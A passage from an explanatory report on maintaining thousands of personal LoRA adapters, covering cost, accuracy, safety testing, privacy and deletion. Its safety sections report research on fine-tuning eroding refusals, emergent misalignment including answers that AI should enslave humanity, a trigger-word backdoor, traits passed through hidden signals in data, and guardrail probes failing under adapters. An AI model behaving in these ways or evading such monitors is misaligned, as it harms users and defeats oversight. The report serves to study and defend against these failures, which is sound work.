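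Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20.44 seconds to train one. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall after about 1,370 users. (Tan and colleagues give 1,450, apparently because they compare it with the fastest kind of personal training rather than with LoRA.) P2P can also produce an updated adapter as soon as there is new history, which is a bigger advantage for an operator whose users change often.

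The evidence on accuracy conflicts. These are the results from Tan and colleagues' own tests, on a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from Sui and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B:

| Task | OPPU (Tan) | P2P (Tan) | OPPU (Sui) | P2P (Sui) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.391 | 0.442 | 0.619 | 0.521 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Product ratings (average error) | 0.281 | 0.383 | 0.181 | 0.215 |
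| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.468 | 0.490 | 0.535 | 0.518 |
| Tweet paraphrases (ROUGE-1) | 0.353 | 0.442 | 0.564 | 0.548 |

P2P beat OPPU on three of these six tasks in the first study and one in the second. Of the ten tasks that Tan and colleagues tested, each method won five. One likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Sui and colleagues trained OPPU's adapters on top of a task adapter, as its inventors intended. Tan and colleagues describe training them directly on each user's history, so the adapters would have had to learn both the task and the user from a few records. P2P learned the task from everyone in its training set. Its advantage on film tags and tweets may therefore come from learning the task better rather than from modelling the user better.

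Tests with the wrong profiles do not settle how much of P2P's accuracy gain depends on using the right person's profile. For users unlike those in the training set, its classification accuracy was 0.581 with the correct profiles and 0.535 with shuffled ones, close to the 0.532 of a model with no personalisation. But accuracy was still 0.570 with what the paper calls a random user profile, so by that measure most of the gain did not depend on having the right person.

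P2P's generated adapters were faster than a general model that received the user's full history in the prompt, but only slightly more accurate on classification. P2P took 40 milliseconds per request, compared with 462 for the general model. On the main test, average classification accuracy was 0.580 for P2P and 0.575 for the general model.

A hypernetwork outputs matrices for one particular base model, so the operator must train it again after an upgrade. It does this once for the whole collection instead of once for each user. The methods compare as follows:

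| Method after an upgrade | What it needs | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each adapter (Chen and colleagues; time from Tan and colleagues) | Labelled history | 2.3 to 2.4 points above the old model on film tags | About 20 seconds per user on a server |
| Reuse the old adapter, as in PortLLM (Xu and colleagues) | Same architecture | Below the original, above no adapter | Almost none |
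| ReLoRA (Xu and colleagues) | Same architecture, task data | Up to 4.6 points above other methods | Up to 8.9 times faster than other methods |
| Heirloom (Chen and colleagues) | Old personal model, preferably past inputs | Within 1.7 points of retraining on film tags | 38 minutes on a phone |
| P2P (Tan and colleagues) | Histories or profiles | Better than OPPU on five of ten tasks | 7.5 hours once, then 0.57 seconds per user |

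The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Time estimates also vary widely. Xu and colleagues calculate that retraining 2,000 adapters would take about 8,000 hours on a graphics processor, at four hours each. Personal adapters train faster because one person's history is much shorter than a normal training set. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 of them would take about 11 hours, and P2P would save only about three and a half of those hours. For 100,000 users, P2P would take 23 hours instead of 568.

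If an operator has kept labelled histories, retraining is usually the safest option and need not be expensive. Updating the models is harder if the operator has deleted the histories, or never had them because they stayed on users' phones. In either case, the new models need testing before users depend on them.

### Returning to fewer models

Two large companies have stopped offering some of these tools. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked when Apple would release a toolkit for version 27 of its operating systems. The reply was, "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." Apple had already advised developers to try prompts and tool calling first, partly because adapters need retraining after system updates.

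OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new training jobs. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every model that customers fine-tuned from them. It recommends a general model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement. Customers can keep using other fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires their base models.

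Most of these adapters served an app or a business rather than one person, so their withdrawal does not prove that personal models are uneconomic. It does limit who can maintain a collection, because a company that wants one now has to use another provider or run an open-weight model itself. Running the model itself lets the company decide when to change the base model.

Neither company published figures on how much accuracy its customers would lose or how much maintenance it would save. Google's speech recognition tests, described earlier, give a better idea of what such a change could do. If the general recogniser trained on disordered speech replaced the personal models, the operator would no longer have to store, load or retrain them, but users would get 55 per cent more errors.

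## Testing thousands of models and protecting the people behind them

An operator that keeps its personal models has to check that each one is safe as well as accurate. Testing the base model alone is not enough, because each adapter turns it into a different model. Training can change answers to requests that appear nowhere in the training data, as in the earlier example where a new record changed the answer to an old one. Refusals are particularly vulnerable because personal training rarely reinforces them. Developers train the base model to decline harmful requests, but few users' histories contain such requests.

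### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this loss in two models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The percentages of answers with the worst rating were:

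| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 500 of them mixed into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 19.7 per cent, still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning. With 1,000, it was 22.1 per cent.

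Both models are now old, and the Llama results come from retraining all the weights. Adapters may do less damage. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared four fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters and found no consistent effect on safety. LoRA and (IA)³ each improved safety in six of 11 categories of harm, while P-Tuning, which learns artificial prompt words, reduced it in all 11. Learned prefixes work in a similar way, which is a reason to test them especially carefully.

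The format of the data may also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier research reporting that harmless examples tend to weaken safety most when they contain lists, bullet points or mathematics. If the same is true of personal data, someone who likes bullet points could end up with a less safe model than someone who likes prose.

### Emergent misalignment

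Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They found it in work first released in 2025, after training models to write insecure code. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and the original model to none. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

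*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as teaching material. These controls suggest that the effect came from what the examples implied rather than from training on code.

The broadest follow-up is a benchmark called EMERGE, from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained a LoRA adapter for each combination of eight open-weight models and 13 datasets known to cause the effect, 104 adapters in all. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ after it, the shift is

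(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, is a shift of 0.5, because it uses up half the room for getting worse. The average shifts over the 13 datasets were:

| Base model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
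| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The choice of base model therefore matters a great deal, and its size is a poor guide. Part of Ministral's result may reflect a loss of ability. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual design, since the adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. The deception figures are less alarming than they look, because the models already gave deceptive answers 46 to 70 per cent of the time before training. Each combination had only one training run, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ.

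For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control adapters on the same prompts with good answers, and these produced almost no shift. That is reassuring for users whose records are harmless, and it contrasts with the 2023 results, though the models, training methods and tests all differ. But real histories are not vetted like the control data. Someone's old messages may include reckless financial tips or confident medical errors, and training on bad advice is one of the known causes of emergent misalignment.

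EMERGE also shows that a short test can miss the problem. Adapters trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to eight questions that researchers commonly use, but shifted by 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Operators may be able to prevent some of this during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Repairing a model afterwards worked less well in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's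 misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering the model towards honesty lowered it only to 20 to 25 per cent.

### Adapters trained on ordinary users' histories

No published study appears to have tested the safety of adapters trained on ordinary users' histories. The studies of personal language models described earlier measured accuracy, and the safety studies used public instruction data or deliberately bad examples.

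The closest evidence comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They trained a separate reward model for each person to score answers by how much that person would like them. For synthetic users, the models became better at predicting preferences but up to 20 per cent worse on tests of safety and reasoning. For five real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, safety and reasoning stayed about the same. But those five mostly agreed with one another, so their models had few personal preferences to learn. Reward models also only score answers, so nobody would use one as an assistant.

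Personal adapters can damage a model's other abilities. *User as Engram* (2026) trained adapters for a 1.2-billion-parameter model on invented facts about 20 users, and 17 of the 20 adapters made the model worse at predicting unrelated text. On base models already trained to follow instructions, a recall test found harm for at most 20 per cent of users.

Putting the history in the prompt does not avoid the safety problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) gave assistants harmless memories of a user and found that harmful requests succeeded more often in most categories. Safety fell most in assistants that retrieved detailed memories and less in those that stored abstract summaries.

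It would not be difficult to test directly whether personal adapters weaken refusals. Researchers could give the same harmful requests to a task model alone, to the model with personal adapters like OPPU's, and to the model with adapters trained on shuffled records from many users. If both kinds of adapter weakened refusals equally, the cause would be further training in general, not anything specific to the individuals.

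### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose that an operator has 10,000 personal models, of which 10 have a dangerous fault. Its test catches 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones:

| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Sound | 9,990 | about 100 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 | about 9,891 |

Only about 8 per cent of the flags are real because the fault is rare, even though the test gives the correct result for 99 per cent of the models. If 1,000 of the models were faulty, the same test would raise 990 flags, and 900 would be real.

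Testing the 109 flagged models again, with the same error rates, would leave about nine flagged, eight of them actually faulty. This estimate holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Asking the same questions again would mostly repeat the first set of false alarms, so the second test needs new questions and preferably a different judge. Retesting only the flagged models would still miss the faulty model that passed the first test.

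Testing every model takes a lot of computing. Giving the 330 harmful instructions from 2023 to each model in the collection would produce 3.3 million answers, all of which need judging. Even then, a model that misbehaves on one harmful request in 1,000 would have a 72 per cent chance of answering all 330 without a mistake. If the operator put 3.3 million harmful requests to one general model instead, the same fault would appear about 3,300 times.

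Some faults appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful instructions when three made-up words followed them. On the standard test, 4.2 per cent of its answers got the worst rating, a lower share than for some of the unmodified models in the table above. With the three words added, 63.3 per cent did.

Screening the weights avoids having to guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 statistics and uses them to separate poisoned adapters from sound ones. Its detector made no mistakes on test adapters from three model families. This is a promising first filter, but a small test can miss rare errors. A detector that clears 100 sound adapters could still have a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, or 300 false alarms among 10,000 sound adapters.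 The paper's detector also looks for planted backdoors, and accidental damage from someone's emails may not show up in the same statistics.

Another option is to monitor models while people use them, with a probe trained on the base model's activations to detect harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that such probes lose their intended error rates when a LoRA adapter changes the model. Adapters trained on safety data degraded the probe more than one trained on general data, possibly because they made harmless requests look more like harmful ones. A probe with a 1 per cent false alarm rate on the base model might therefore have a much higher rate on some users' models. Persona vectors could have the same weakness when used as monitors, since they also depend on where a trait lies in the activations.

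### What a random sample can show

An operator that cannot test every model thoroughly can test a random sample. Suppose that it tests 300 models and finds no fault. If a share p of the collection were faulty, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of its models are faulty. In a collection of 10,000, that still allows about 100 faulty models, and it clears none of the 9,700 that the operator did not test. With only 10 faulty models, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 74 per cent of the time.

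The calculation also assumes that the test catches every fault. If it catches 90 per cent of them, the limit rises to about 1.1 per cent. The result no longer applies once the operator retrains the adapters or replaces the base model.

Sampling is much better at detecting widespread damage. If an update to the base model made 5 per cent of the adapters unsafe, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 unsafe ones. An operator could test a sample after every update and screen the whole collection only if that test finds a problem.

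*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took this approach to public adapters. It drew 40 at random for each of two families of base model, and only 6 of the 80 (7.5 per cent) passed. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per cent. Most failures were mundane. Two-thirds of the adapters that loaded were for a different base model from the one the audit had specified, and others had weights so close to zero that they did almost nothing. The audit shows that an adapter can fail without being misaligned, though an operator with good records of its own models should have a far higher pass rate.

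### One general model can fail everyone

A general model is easier to test, but a fault that testing misses affects every user. Suppose that any model has a 0.1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault. Among 10,000 users, the expected number affected is 10 whether they share one model or have separate models with independent faults. If they share one, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that everybody is affected, and otherwise nobody is. Separate models would almost certainly leave somebody affected, but very probably no more than about 20 people.

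Researchers call reliance on a single model algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a formal analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in 2021 showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, both will reject 1 per cent of them if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they use the same algorithm.

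Raghavan has since become more doubtful about the danger of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the common objections to it fail and the others are not decisive. In particular, they doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be excluded everywhere. The extent of monoculture is also hard to establish. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the estimated amount can fall almost to zero depending on what the analyst counts as independent. Two models may make the same mistakes because they share a flaw, or because some questions are hard for any model.

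The case against a single model is weaker for personal assistants than for employers. A rejected applicant needs a second, different opinion, whereas most users ask only their own assistant. A fault that affects everyone is also more likely to attract attention, while ten people with faulty personal models may each assume they phrased the question badly.

Adapters on one base model are not independent. If the base model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, almost every personal version probably will too, because hardly anyone's history contains the correct dose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites the general argument that a shared base model passes its biases to every application built on it. A collection of adapters can therefore have both common faults from the base model and individual faults from personal training.

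A shared teacher model that produces training data for everyone's adapters could also spread faults. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a GPT-4.1 model that became misaligned after training on insecure code and then generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. An operator therefore cannot rely on reading the teacher's data to find such a fault.

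### What an adapter reveals about its owner

An adapter is personal data. An OPPU adapter is 8.39 MB, small enough to email, and anyone who steals it needs only the public base model to run an imitation of its owner. LINEUP's eight numbers are less useful alone, but Sui and colleagues still call for access controls on the numbers, the histories and the shared parts.

Goel and colleagues made the most direct measurement of what weights reveal. Their reader scored 4.22 out of 5 at naming the headline behind an adapter's training stories, but it was trained on thousands of similar adapters, which a thief might not have. Behaviour can also identify people, as the personal chess networks showed.

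A membership inference attack has the narrower aim of determining whether a model's training data included a particular record. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects 15 such attacks on LoRA models and strengthens several by using the base model for comparison. The comparison helps because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the adapted model has an error of 1.2 on each of two sentences, while the base model has an error of 1.3 on the first and 3.0 on the second. The first sentence is probably common wording. The second became much easier to predict after personal training, so it, or something like it, was probably in the user's records. Anyone who steals an adapter for a public base model can make this comparison.

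*SPRInG* found little sign that personal adapters memorise their training texts. It compared how well 20 users' adapters wrote abstracts for items they had trained on and for items held back, and found no consistent advantage for the training items. This suggests that the adapters mostly learned habits rather than individual texts. But the comparison did not test an attack, and an average over many items can hide a few that the model has memorised exactly, such as an address that appears in every letter.

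*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) likewise found that personal adapters picked up a user's style but confidently made up facts that were missing from the user's history. It suggests that adapters might carry style without leaking facts, though it includes no formal privacy experiment. Even if so, someone who stole an adapter could use it to write convincing messages in the user's name.

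Keeping adapters on users' devices removes the central store that a thief would want most. It also prevents the operator from testing the adapters, unless each device runs the safety test and reports the result.

### What deletion requires

Deleting a person's data is simple in principle if they have a fully separate model. The operator deletes the person's records and adapter, along with earlier versions, backups, copies in servers' memory and any test answers kept for comparison. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends that users be able to inspect, edit and delete what a system holds about them, but treats secure deletion and resistance to membership inference as separate problems that its method does not solve. Deletion is just as easy with a general model that reads histories from a database, provided nobody has trained the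 model on those histories.

Most personal designs also have shared parts that may have been trained on a user's records. OPPU's task adapter, LINEUP's factors, P2P's hypernetwork and the teacher behind a distilled model all use many people's records. Deleting one user's adapter or eight numbers does not remove any influence that user's records had on these shared parts.

The surest remedy is to retrain the shared part without that person's data. For P2P's hypernetwork this would take about seven and a half hours, so an operator might collect a month's requests and handle them together. In OPPU, removing one person would mean retraining the task adapter and then all the personal adapters. For 10,000 users, that would take about 57 hours of computing, as much as the weekly update described earlier, and the operator would then have to test the whole collection again.

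Retraining can itself expose the person who left. Suppose that a shared part contains the average stress rating of 1,000 users, which is 50, and that the average becomes 49.96 after one user's deletion. Anyone who sees both versions can calculate

1,000 × 50 − 999 × 49.96 ≈ 90

and so recover that user's rating. Neural networks do not give up their data this easily, but the comparison of two versions is still informative. Removing several people at once makes it harder to attribute the change to any of them. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model and hides the rest with random noise, offers a formal guarantee but usually reduces accuracy.

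Deletion is hardest when operators build one person's model out of other people's. *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (2025) describes a method that finds users who resemble the new user and mixes their adapters. The method penalises mixtures that are too similar to the contributors, which reduces what a mixture reveals about them but does not remove their contribution. If a contributor's adapter went into 40 other models, those models still depend on it after the original is deleted. The operator would have to mix all 40 again without it, which is possible only if the operator recorded whose adapters went into each.
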